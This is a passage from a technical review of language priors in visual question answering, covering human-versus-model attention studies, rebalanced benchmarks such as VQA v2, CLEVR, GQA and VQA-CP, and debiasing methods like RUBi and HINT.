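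In the best-known case, the plain model was asked the colour of green safety cones in a picture. The training data contained almost the same question, but always with orange cones. "Green" and "cone" had each appeared separately in training, but the model still answered incorrectly. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh concluded that such models lack compositionality, the ability to combine familiar concepts in a new way. One example isn't enough to establish this, because the picture vector may have contained too little information about the colour of a small object. In another example, the model answered "black and white" when asked the breed of a Clydesdale horse. The nearest training examples were also questions about the breed or kind of horse, and their recorded answer was "brown".

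### Whose fault was it?

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh added that this behaviour is in some sense "correct", because the models had captured the statistics of the dataset, as the training objective required. Cones are usually orange, just as the bananas in the earlier example are usually yellow, so training gives a model no reason to check their colour, and a test set with the same pattern will seldom reveal whether it does. Researchers therefore later built a version of the data with different common answers in training and test.

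On this view, most of the fault lies with the data and the objective, and so with the people who chose them, rather than with a failure of training. But the models also differed. One model gave the same answer for at least half the pictures on 56% of repeated questions, while another did so on 40%, with the same questions, pictures and kind of objective. Better designs or picture features evidently helped before anyone changed the dataset.

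### Machine attention and human attention

The attention models seemed to offer a more direct check, because their weights can be drawn as a map over the picture. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) compared these maps with the places people look. The researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers a blurred picture with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen just enough of the picture, by rubbing it with the mouse, for someone else to answer the question. Other people then answered from the partly sharpened pictures and scored 78.7%, against 80.0% with the originals, so the workers had sharpened nearly everything that mattered.

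The team divided each map into 14 × 14 cells, ranked the cells by weight and calculated the correlation between the human and machine rankings. The correlation was 0.25 for stacked attention and at most 0.26 for co-attention. Two people's maps for the same question had a correlation of 0.62. Even a program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer reached 0.50, about twice the figure for the VQA models.

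Much of that program's success came from favouring the centre of the picture, where people also tended to look. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps with no positive correlation with a central blob, the program's score fell to −0.06. The best co-attention map now did better, but it scored only 0.11, and stacked attention scored 0.04. This selection left only hard cases, so the low scores probably understate the agreement on ordinary questions. Still, they give little reason to think that the models had learned to attend to the same regions as people.

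It is harder to tell from this whether a model's answers were grounded, meaning based on the part of the picture the question is about. A model with a low correlation may still be using the right evidence. Das and colleagues note that if a cat is enough to answer a question, so is any larger region containing the cat, and a model can spread its weight over that region. A high correlation doesn't establish grounding either, since the model may still answer from the language prior.

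Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four small captioning models and compared their attention with the eye movements of 49 people. The two models with LSTMs matched human gaze best, reaching 81–89% of the agreement between one person and another. Yet they spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 image regions, and their attention maps changed less between two tasks than people's did. This study and the one by Das and colleagues both used rank correlation. It depends only on the order of the regions, so tiny differences in a nearly flat map can produce a high score.

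Some current models adjust their attention to the task. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the attention maps of Google's Gemma during a search task had an average correlation of 0.63 with the gaze of people who were searching, but only 0.07 with the gaze of people looking freely. This is a clear advance on the maps of 2016, but it does not show what the model's answer depends on.

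### Testing what an answer depends on

Attention can still be a useful warning sign. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly models describing pictures attended to their own earlier words when naming each object. High scores often meant that the object was not in the picture. For a randomly chosen pair of one real and one invented object, the invented one scores higher about 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the best competing method, which uses attention to the picture. Computing the score requires no extra runs of the model. But the tests covered only picture descriptions by older, fairly small models. The typical VQA answer is a single word, with no earlier words to attend to, so its score would be zero.

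Changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer follows is a stronger test. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They kept only cases in which the model gave the expected answer when it had no picture. Then they measured

margin = logit("eagle") − logit("parrot")

where a logit is the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. A positive margin means the model favours the answer in the picture, and a negative one means it favours the prior. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it also registers changes too small to alter the answer.

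The researchers next degraded either the unexpected object or other parts of the picture. Across the eleven open models, blurring only the object lowered the average margin by 0.59 to 1.91, which cut the odds in favour of the picture's answer to between about a half and a seventh of their original value. Turning the object grey also lowered the margin, but doing the same to an equal area elsewhere moved it by at most 0.13. For nine of the models, the researchers also blurred the whole picture and then restored the object, which typically covered about a tenth of the pixels. This raised the share of answers that agreed with the picture by 10 to 35 points, while restoring an equal area elsewhere made little difference. These tests give good evidence, which no attention map could provide, that the answers depended on the right part of the picture.

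The open models gave the picture's answer in 64% to 82% of these cases. The commercial models gave it more often, at 90% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 92% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 95% for Gemini 4 Argon. These three figures leave out replies that matched neither answer. When Vankadaru and DuTell cropped the picture to the object, the commercial models still gave the picture's answer 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 30% to 51% when they cropped it to an area of the same size elsewhere. Each comparison used only 41 to 58 pictures.

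The method works best when the answer depends on one object. Vankadaru and DuTell also tried three of the open models on yes/no questions about ordinary photographs, pairing each question with two photographs that required different answers. Turning the relevant object grey changed the margin about as much as turning everything else grey. Without a picture, the models mostly defaulted to "yes" or "no" rather than relying on any expectation about the object, and their accuracy was 22 to 37 points lower on the photographs that contradicted this default.

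## Benchmarks rebuilt so that guessing fails

Guessing helped models in training and barely hurt their test scores, so one remedy was to change the data. From 2015 onwards, researchers built benchmarks on which knowing the common answers would help less. Each design removed some of the old regularities but left others in place or introduced new ones.

### Why equal totals are not enough

Making "yes" and "no" equally common overall would not have stopped models from guessing. Suppose half the questions in a test are "Is there a clock?", always with the answer "yes", and the other half are "Is the woman flying?", always with the answer "no". A model can score 100% without using the images.

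Real questions showed milder versions of this. Goyal and colleagues found that in VQA v1, the answer to questions beginning "Is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time. In the clip-art half of the dataset, always answering "no" scored 98% on questions beginning "Are there leaves on", apparently because people asked about leaves mainly when the trees were bare. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that stored only the most common answer for each four-word opening. It scored 75.11% on the clip-art yes/no questions, compared with 68.67% for always answering "yes".

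The balance therefore has to hold for each question separately. In a balanced pair, the same question is asked about two similar pictures and has a different answer for each. A blind model must give the same answer both times, so if people agree on the answers, it gets at least one wrong. If every question in a test belongs to such a pair, no blind model can score more than 50%.

Balanced pairs also change what training rewards. When "yes" and "no" are equally likely for a given question, a blind model does best by giving each a probability of one half, for an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A model that uses the picture can bring the loss close to zero.

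### Editing clip-art scenes

Zhang and colleagues made the first such pairs for VQA from the clip-art scenes, using only yes/no questions. Clip art was easy to edit. A worker could drag the sun out from behind a cloud, which was hardly possible with a photograph in 2015. Workers saw a scene, a question and its answer, and had to flip the answer by changing the scene as little as possible. They were told to try changing facial expressions and poses first, then moving objects, and only then adding or removing them. The question also had to remain valid, so if the question was whether the woman was sitting on the couch, a worker could make her stand up but not delete her.

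The researchers compared three models. The first was blind, meaning it received only the question. The second also received a summary listing the objects in the whole scene and in each quarter of it. The third used a simple form of attention. It reduced "Is the girl walking the bike?" to "girl, walking, bike", found the two objects and used a detailed description of them and their surroundings. The first two columns of results give VQA accuracy in percent. The last gives the percentage of pairs for which the model answered correctly for both scenes.

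| Model and training data | Original test | Balanced test | Both scenes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, unbalanced | 78.90 | 65.98 | 0 |
| Whole scene, unbalanced | 78.49 | 65.89 | 3.20 |
| Attention, unbalanced | 79.20 | 68.08 | 9.84 |
| Blind, balanced | 60.80 | 63.33 | 0 |
| Whole scene, balanced | 69.19 | 71.03 | 23.13 |
| Attention, balanced | 72.80 | 74.65 | 34.73 |

On the original test, the three models trained on unbalanced data scored almost the same, and the whole-scene model did slightly worse than the blind one. The pair scores separate them clearly, but also show how little even the best model had learned. Tossing a coin for each scene would get both right in 25% of pairs. The whole-scene model trained on balanced data fell just short of that, and the attention model beat it by only ten points. Poor object recognition can't explain this, since the models were given the identities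 of the clip-art objects.

The ordinary accuracy figures look much better than the pair scores, partly because the scoring rule is lenient when people disagree. Always answering "no" earned 63.85% on the balanced test. The test was also not perfectly balanced. Workers could not flip the answer in about 6% of cases (the clip-art library had no rain, for example), and in another 15% the new majority answer was not the one the editor intended. The pair scores leave out all these cases.

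### Pairs of photographs: VQA v2

Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs and to all types of question. Since they could not edit the photographs, they had workers find a second photograph to pair with each original. Each worker saw a question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original, measured by the distance between VGGNet features. The worker had to pick one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", the new photograph had to include a woman. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph.

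The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million question-picture pairs, almost twice as many as VQA v1. Goyal and colleagues retrained several existing models and tested them on the validation questions. The table gives VQA accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Old | Old | Balanced, same size | Balanced, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Old | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced |
| Blind LSTM | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
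| Plain LSTM model with picture | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| Co-attention | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| Bilinear pooling (2016 challenge winner) | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

The challenge winner's accuracy fell by 6.14 percentage points when only the test changed. It fell the most on yes/no questions, from 81.20% to 70.40%. The weaker language prior is probably enough to explain the winner's loss, because the blind model, which never sees the pictures, lost 6.81 points. The new pictures may also have been harder to interpret, since VGGNet's descriptions of the two pictures in a pair were so similar.

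Training on balanced data recovered most of the loss, but more of the gain came from the extra data than from the balance. A balanced training set similar in size to the old one raised the winner's score by 1.86 points, and the full balanced set, about twice as large, added another 3.06. The balance had a clearer effect on the winner's lead over the blind model, which was about 12 points on the old data and 16 after training on the full balanced set.

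Even after balanced training, the co-attention model got at least one picture wrong in most pairs. When trained on the old data, it answered correctly for both pictures in 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 59.9%. With balanced training, it answered correctly for both in 17.7% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 49.4%.

Goyal and colleagues also argued that the old benchmark's priors had hidden differences between models. In the 2016 challenge, the top four entries differed by at most 0.15 points on yes/no questions, but by 7.03 points on questions in the "other" category.

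### What the pairs missed

On the official VQA v2 test set, the blind model scored 44.26% overall and 67.01% on yes/no questions. The overall score is not far below the blind LSTM's 50.39% on VQA v1, even though VQA v2 was designed to make guessing fail.

One reason is that many questions were never paired with a second picture. Workers marked 22% of them "not possible", and in about 9% of the pairs they did find, the most common answer was the same for both pictures. For every 100 original questions, that leaves 22 single questions and 78 pairs, about seven of which are not really balanced. Someone who couldn't see the pictures but had one right answer to each question would get 22 + 78 + 7 = 107 of the 178 question-picture combinations right, or 60%. This rough calculation treats every question as distinct and ignores partial credit, but it shows that the design left a lot of room for guessing.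 *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) puts the share of unbalanced questions at 29%, which matches the 22 single questions plus the seven failed pairs.

Partial credit also helped guessers. Always answering "yes" still scored 61.20% on yes/no questions. For other questions, the two answers only had to differ, so some answers could remain much more common than others. "Baseball" and "tennis" dominated the sports questions less than before but were still the most frequent answers.

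The missing 22% were not a random sample, so they matter more than their number suggests. Workers often failed because the object was small, so similar-looking photographs did not contain it. They also failed when the answer they needed was rare. For "What color is the banana?", they needed a banana that was not yellow, and usually none of the 24 photographs had one. The question then stayed in the dataset without a partner, and a model could still answer "yellow" without using the image. Pairs were missing largely where the answer rarely varied, which is where the language prior is strongest. A good score on VQA v2 was therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle rare objects, and later tests with unusual pictures found many failures on them.

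Goyal and colleagues thought that showing workers more photographs would help, but would cost more and not fully close the gap, since COCO may not contain any picture of a flying woman. In *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019) considered it infeasible to rebalance every kind of question in a large collection of photographs, and added that doing so might discard useful information about what is typical. They preferred tests that correct for the bias when scoring or, like VQA-CP in the next section, change the common answers between training and test.

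### Generated scenes: CLEVR

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, avoided the search for suitable photographs by generating both pictures and questions. Their 100,000 scenes contain three to ten simple objects each. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours, so there are only 96 kinds. A computer draws each scene from a complete description, and each question corresponds to a small program that runs on that description. For "How many red things are there?" the program is

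count(filter_color(red, scene()))

In CLEVR, each question is paired with a program that computes its answer. For "How many red objects are there?", the program takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones and counts them. The question generator discards questions that have no clear answer, and drops others until the answers to each family of similar questions are roughly equally common. The scene contains everything needed for the answer, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

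This worked well for questions about an object's properties. A blind LSTM answered about 12.5% of colour questions correctly, which is chance level for eight colours. But it reached 60% on whether an object was present, where chance is 50%, and 42% on counting. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the length of the description helped the model guess, since a scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube".

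The researchers knew which steps each question required, so they could also locate failures more precisely than with photographs. Every model, including one with stacked attention, scored about 50% on questions about whether two objects had the same colour, size, shape or material. The stacked-attention model was good at naming the properties of single objects, so the difficulty was in comparing them.

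Another experiment tested the green cone problem under controlled conditions. In training, all cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. The test swapped the two sets of colours. The attention model's accuracy on the colours of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%, although it had seen every shape and every colour many times. This is evidence that such models did not handle colour and shape independently, and it is much better evidence than a single cone.

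This control limited CLEVR to a very small world. Kafle and Kanan objected that its questions demand difficult language processing but little vision. Hudson and Manning objected that it has so few objects and properties that a model could memorise every combination. *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022), a survey of datasets and methods, notes that computer-generated pictures do not always reflect the lighting, variety and ambiguity of real ones, and that the questions are unlike those real users would ask. Johnson and colleagues had themselves warned that a hand-written system with built-in knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well there but be useless elsewhere. In 2019, Kafle and colleagues reported that most methods developed for photographs did poorly on generated scenes, and vice versa.

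### Averaging over question types: TDIUC

Kafle and Kanan kept the photographs and changed the scoring. Their dataset, the Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC), has 1.65 million questions of 12 types, such as counting, colour and position. Some came from existing datasets, volunteers wrote a few, and programs generated the rest from labels on the pictures. The main score is the average of the 12 accuracies:

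mean per type = (accuracy on type 1 + … + accuracy on type 12) ÷ 12

With this score, a model can't make up for failing at rare types by doing well on common ones. A blind model got 62.74% of all questions right, but its mean per type was only 39.31%. The ranking of models changed too. A simple network without attention beat bilinear pooling without attention by 81.07% to 79.20% in ordinary accuracy, but lost by 60.87% to 65.75% in mean per type.

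A stricter version first averages over the different answers within each question type, so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one. On questions about the kind of animal, furniture or food in a picture, the score for bilinear pooling with attention fell from 85.54% to 23.22%, because its high score had come mostly from a few common answers.

TDIUC also gave one of the clearest demonstrations of how unbalanced data affects a model. Kafle and Kanan took the 2016 challenge winner, trained on VQA v1 and another dataset, and gave it questions about whether an object was present, half with the answer "no". It got 86.3% of the "yes" questions right but only 11.2% of the "no" questions. After training on TDIUC, the same design scored 95.02% and 92.26%. The design was capable of recognising that an object was absent, but its earlier training data had done little to teach this.

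The dataset had its own weaknesses. To make models check the picture, Kafle and Kanan added "absurd" questions about objects that were not there, with the right answer "Does not apply". The blind model got 96.71% of these right, but only 6.77% of identically worded questions about pictures that did contain the object, because it had learned which questions were usually absurd. The programs that wrote the counting and presence questions also skipped objects covering fewer than 2,000 pixels, so small objects were again left out. And since there were 657,134 questions about presence but only 521 about what objects are used for, each question about use had about 1,260 times as much influence on the mean as each question about presence.

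### Questions built from scene graphs: GQA

Hudson and Manning wanted to combine CLEVR's control over the questions with real photographs. They used scene graphs, in which people had listed the objects in a photograph, their properties and the relations between them. From the graphs of 113,018 photographs, a program generated 22 million questions, such as "What color is the fruit on the right side, red or green?". It then removed many of the questions with the most common answers, leaving 1.7 million. This made the answers within each group of questions more evenly distributed but kept their order of frequency, so if "red" had been the most common answer for apples, it remained so.

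A blind LSTM, which saw only the questions, scored 41.07% on GQA, compared with 54.06% for the best model and 89.3% for people. The blind score was only about three points lower than on VQA v2, so flattening the distribution of answers had not made guessing much less successful. The LSTM scored 61.90% on questions with two possible answers but 22.69% on open questions, compared with 27.37% for the blind model on the "other" questions of VQA v2.

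The programs behind the questions also let Hudson and Manning test whether a model's answers were consistent. If a red apple is to the left of the plate, for example, the plate must be to the right of the apple. After a model answered a question correctly, they checked its answers to other questions that followed logically from it. The best model got 81.59% of these right, and people got 98.4%. The blind LSTM got 68.68%, so much of a model's apparent consistency could also come from guessing.

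GQA has no questions about why something is happening, and none that require reading text or outside knowledge. Its questions are also worded differently from those people write. When trained on VQA, the best model scored 39.8% on GQA, slightly less than the blind LSTM trained on GQA. Models evidently learned, in part, how to answer the style of question in their training dataset.

### Passing the human score on VQA v2

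VQA v2 nevertheless remained the standard measure of progress. The 2016 challenge winner scored 62.27% on the official VQA v2 test set, and the 2021 winner scored 79.34%. In November 2021, *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues) reported that a system built at the Chinese company Alibaba had passed the human score. The table gives VQA accuracy in percent.

| | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
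|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's system | 93.55 | 72.01 | 72.67 | 81.26 |
| People | 95.48 | 81.29 | 67.97 | 80.83 |

Yan and colleagues called this human parity, which they described as an important milestone in artificial intelligence. But the system's lead came entirely from the "other" category, where exact matching puts people at a disadvantage. People were still ahead on yes/no questions, and they led by more than nine points on number questions.

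The system also combined many parts. Forty-six models voted on an answer from a fixed list of 3,129 answers, and a separate network could pass a question to a module for reading text or one for reading clocks. The best single model scored 77.61%. Without the text and clock modules, the combination reached 80.05% on the development questions, which would not have been enough.

Yan and colleagues sorted 1,000 validation questions by the abilities they required. The system scored higher than people on questions that needed specialised knowledge, such as breeds of dog or styles of furniture (68.14% against 59.76%), but far lower on those that required reading text (52.03% against 76.62%). In one picture, it mistook a boy playing a video game for a baseball player because of how he was moving.

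The rise from 62% to 81% was too large to come from better guessing alone, given that the blind model had scored 44%. But the test still included questions without a balanced partner, and the overall score does not separate them from the rest. In 2019, before this result, Kafle and colleagues had warned that scores near or above human level could be misleading for this kind of reason.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

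Generated benchmarks are still common, and they often contain patterns left by their generators. In CV-Bench, a recent benchmark of visual skills, Brown and colleagues found 64 questions about whether books or another object was closer. The correct answer was books in 60 of them. Training a text-only model on part of the benchmark raised its score on the rest by 13.1 points.

They deleted questions instead of adding pictures. For the video benchmark VSI-Bench, they wrote filters for each type of question and removed 54% of the questions. The score of a model trained on similar questions then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. This widened the gap between the two scores from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged on average.

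Deleting questions prevents guessing only when the guesses rely on patterns in the benchmark itself. On MMMU, where models guess mainly from knowledge, removing the most suspicious questions had no more effect than removing questions at random. Deletion can also skew the mix of questions that remain. The VSI-Bench filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the smaller set as a separate test rather than a replacement.

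## Changing the common answers between training and test

VQA v2 weakened the language prior, but models could still exploit what was left of it, because the common answers in the training data were also common in the test. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) redivided the existing questions and pictures between training and test so that the usual training answer to a type of question was rarely right in the test. They named the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". It became the standard test for methods meant to stop models from guessing, and in 2020 critics used it to argue that several of those methods did not work as claimed.

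### Why random splits reward memorised answers

Dataset makers usually decide at random whether an example goes into training or the test. The answers to any kind of question then have nearly the same frequencies in both parts:

P(a | q, training) ≈ P(a | q, test)

This makes sense for predicting how a system will do on more data of the same kind. But it also means that every regularity in the training data helps a model on the test, including those that come only from how workers wrote the questions. If "white" is the answer to a quarter of the colour questions in training, it will be the answer to about a quarter in the test. A model can get those questions right whether it recognises white things or has only memorised the word.

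The same four researchers had earlier made C-VQA, a split of VQA v1 that tested new combinations of familiar concepts. The common answers to each type of question were almost the same in training and test, so guessing them still worked.

### Regrouping by question type and answer

VQA-CP v1 and VQA-CP v2 rearrange the training and validation questions of VQA v1 and VQA v2. Agrawal and colleagues first grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but not if the dog is black and the plate is white.

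Each whole group goes into either training or the test. A program puts one group into the test, finds which words in its question type and answer are still missing from training, and then gives training the group that supplies most of the missing words. It repeats this until the test holds about a third of the data, and the rest goes to training. As a result, a model seldom fails just because a word was missing from its training. In version 2, 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers. The training and test pictures are also of the same kind. Training uses about 121,000 photographs and the test about 98,000, but VQA has only 204,721 in total, so some must appear in both with different questions.

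A small invented dataset of 120 questions shows the effect. Half the questions begin "Is the person" and half "What color is the".

| Question type and answer | Random split: training | Random split: test | Changing priors: training | Changing priors: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person: no | 24 | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| Is the person: yes | 16 | 8 | 0 | 24 |
| What color is the: white | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
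| What color is the: black | 12 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| What color is the: red | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

A guesser that gives the most common training answer for each type answers "no" and "white". With the random split, it gets 12 + 10 = 22 of the 40 test questions right, or 55%. With changing priors, it gets none of the 42 right. A model can do better only by recognising black things in the pictures, although "black" was never the right answer to a training question that began this way. In the real dataset, the model would have been trained on "black" as an answer to other types of question.

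In this example, someone who knew how the split was made could also exploit it by answering "yes" and "black", the answers missing from training, and get all 42 questions right without looking at a picture.

In practice, the training and test answers overlap, because people disagree about answers and only one answer per question determines its group. Always giving the most common training answer for each question type scores 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. But the common answers still change a lot. For questions beginning "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test set.

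### How far the scores fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained existing models on each version of the data and tested them on the matching test questions. The table gives VQA accuracy in percent. The neural module network assembles a different network for each question from small reusable parts.

| | VQA v2, all | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 64.42 | 19.36 |
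| Blind LSTM | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
| Plain LSTM model with picture | 51.61 | 19.73 | 73.06 | 34.25 |
| Neural module network | 51.62 | 27.47 | 73.38 | 38.94 |
| Stacked attention | 52.02 | 24.96 | 68.89 | 38.35 |
| Bilinear pooling (2016 challenge winner) | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |

The plain model lost almost 32 points, more than any other model, and scored less than four points above the blind LSTM. Bilinear pooling lost 23 points. The difference between the two was greatest on "other" questions, where the plain model fell from 39.85% to 14.41% and bilinear pooling fell only from 51.76% to 40.57%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that models with attention and stronger image processing had more information to use when the prior failed. On questions with numerical answers, every model dropped to between 11% and 12%.

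The yes/no scores are the best evidence that these models learned priors. Random guessing gets about half of such questions right, but the models scored between 34% and 41%. Weak picture features alone would make the mistakes random and leave the score near 50%. To score reliably below 50%, a model must have learned something that points to the wrong answer, and here that was the usual answer in training. In VQA-CP v1, for example, the usual answer to questions beginning "Is there a" is "no" in training and "yes" in the test. All the models lost around 70 points on these questions.

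### GVQA: separating concepts from kinds of answer

Agrawal and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the Grounded VQA model (GVQA). They argued that a model can use a question to work out both what to recognise in the picture and what kind of answer would make sense. A standard model learns both from the same examples and can confuse them, so it may learn that plates are white instead of learning that the question calls for a colour.

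GVQA has separate components for the two jobs. One receives the question without its opening words, finds the relevant region with stacked attention and scores about 2,000 concepts, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another reads the whole question but never receives the picture. It predicts which of 50 clusters of answers, such as colours, the answer belongs to. If c stands for the concept scores and k for the cluster scores, copied to every concept in the cluster, the answer probabilities are

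softmax(F(c + k))

where F is a small trainable network. Asked for the colour of a dog, the model should answer "black" because that is the only concept it has recognised that is also a colour. For yes/no questions, a rule picks out the concept to check, such as "green" in "Is the cone green?", and another small network decides whether the concept is present.

GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for the stacked attention model it was built on. The gain came almost entirely from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.35% to 57.99%, while accuracy on "other" questions rose by only 0.40 points. The average gain across four more splits of the same kind was 7.14 points, so the improvement was not specific to one split. But GVQA lost 3.78 points on the ordinary VQA v2 data, and a bilinear pooling model with no special protection against priors scored higher than GVQA on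 VQA-CP v2.

### An adversary that guesses from the question

GVQA needed a new design. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, changed only the training of existing models. They attached a small blind network, the adversary, which takes the model's question vector and tries to guess the answer. If it succeeds, the vector contains enough information for guessing. Training therefore sets the two against each other:

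min over the VQA model, max over the adversary: L_VQA − λL_Q

L_VQA is the model's loss, L_Q the adversary's, and λ the strength of the penalty. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce L_Q and the model's question encoder to increase it. If λ is too high, the encoder even loses the information that "What color" calls for a colour.

The researchers added a term that rewards the model for becoming more certain once it has the picture:

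H(a | q) − H(a | q, v)

H is entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many answers and low when one answer dominates. The first entropy is calculated from the adversary's answer probabilities and the second from the full model's.

Together the two terms raised stacked attention's score on VQA-CP v2 from 24.96% to 33.29%. With the same terms, Up-Down, a newer model that applies attention to detected objects rather than squares of a grid, rose only from 39.74% to 41.17% overall. It gained 23 points on yes/no questions but lost almost 11 on "other" questions.

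Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, found the same pattern with their own version of the adversary. On VQA-CP v1, yes/no accuracy rose from 42.58% to 77.64%, but accuracy on "other" questions fell from 42.71% to 26.97%. The model trained with the adversary answered "beach" when asked for an animal. It also failed on a question about the colour of mustard, where knowing that mustard is yellow would have helped. On questions held back from the VQA-CP v2 training set, where the usual answers had not changed, the adversary lowered accuracy from 67.76% to 56.90%. Besides the prior, the method removed some of what the models needed to understand the question.

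### Training alongside a blind model

Two methods from 2019 trained the main model alongside a blind model, which was discarded before testing. The blind model was meant to account for whatever could be guessed without the image, so that the main model had to learn the rest.

In *RUBi* (2019), Cadene, Dancette and colleagues multiplied each of the main model's answer scores by a number between 0 and 1 that came from a blind branch:

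masked scores = f(v, q) × σ(b(q))

Here f(v, q) is the main model's scores, b(q) is the blind branch's scores, and σ is the sigmoid function. The paper's example is a question about the colour of a banana. If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.94 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from the example. If the banana is green, the mask favours the wrong answer and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, so the main model learns more.

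RUBi raised the accuracy of the team's own base model from 38.46% to 47.11% on VQA-CP v2, but lowered it by about two points on VQA v2. Sampling the training questions so that all answers to each question type were equally common raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 to 42.11%, a little under half of RUBi's gain. There was little evidence that RUBi directed models' attention to more relevant parts of the image. The correlation between the base model's attention and human attention maps went from 0.431 to 0.443, and for the Up-Down model it fell slightly.

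Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, combined probabilities instead:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g log b)

where p comes from the main model, b from a blind model that knows only the question type, and g is a weight. With g = 1, this amounts to multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. Clark and colleagues justify it with Bayes' rule. If the question type and the rest of the example are independent once the answer is known, then

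P(a | everything) ∝ P(a | the rest) × P(a | question type) ÷ P(a)

The blind model estimates the probability of each answer given the question type, so the main model should learn to estimate it given the rest of the input. In practice the researchers dropped the division by P(a), partly because they also wanted to remove the overall preference for common answers.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the blind model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1. For a yellow banana, the combination gives "yellow" 0.9 even when the main model gives both answers equal probability. For a green banana, the combination gives "green" 0.9 only if the main model gives "green" 81 times the probability of "yellow". The exceptions therefore change the main model most during training, and these are the cases where it needs the picture to answer correctly.

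Fixing g at 1 raised Up-Down's score only from 39.18% to 39.93%. The blind model is more reliable for some questions than for others, and the main model can learn to cancel out the blind model's mistakes, which distorts the main model's answers when it is used alone. The learned-mixin version therefore sets g separately for each example. It gave the blind model a weight of 5.61 for a "How many animals?" question with the answer "2", but only 0.17 for a picture of 17 birds. This version scored 48.69%. Adding a penalty that stops the model from ignoring the blind model raised the score to 52.05%. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of that penalty on the test set, which they acknowledged as an important caveat.

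### HINT: training on regions that people marked

Another approach was to teach models where to look. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used the human attention maps that Das and colleagues had collected, which covered about 6% of the data. For every region r of a picture, they measured how sensitive the score of the correct answer was to that region:

α_r = ∂o/∂r₁ + ∂o/∂r₂ + …

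where o is the score of the correct answer and r₁, r₂ and so on are the numbers that describe the region. They then compared all pairs of regions. Whenever α ranked a pair in the opposite order to the human map, the loss grew by the difference between the two values. The usual VQA loss was added with a weight, so that the model would still learn to answer correctly.

HINT raised Up-Down's score on VQA-CP v2 from 39.49% to 46.73% and also slightly improved its score on VQA v2. Training the attention weights to match the human maps instead left the VQA-CP score at 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that a region can receive a lot of attention and still have little effect on a model's later layers. They tested this by hiding regions one at a time and measuring how much the answer's score changed. Ranking regions by attention had a correlation of only 0.10 with ranking them by this change,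 compared with 0.48 for α.

After training with HINT, the correlation between α and the human maps on new pictures rose from −0.09 to 0.18. The researchers concluded that their model was now "right for the right reasons".

### Do the right regions matter?

The table shows where the gains on VQA-CP v2 came from. Each entry gives VQA accuracy before and after the remedy.

| | Added to | All | Yes/no | Other |
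|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVQA | Stacked attention | 24.96 → 31.30 | 38.35 → 57.99 | 21.74 → 22.14 |
| Adversary with entropy term | Up-Down | 39.74 → 41.17 | 42.27 → 65.49 | 46.05 → 35.48 |
| RUBi | The team's own model | 38.46 → 47.11 | 42.85 → 68.65 | 43.20 → 43.18 |
| HINT | Up-Down | 39.49 → 46.73 | 45.21 → 67.27 | 42.98 → 45.88 |

Yes/no accuracy rose by 20 to 26 points, while accuracy on "other" questions rose by at most three. If the models had learned to use the picture better, we would expect a larger gain on "other" questions, where the picture had always helped most.

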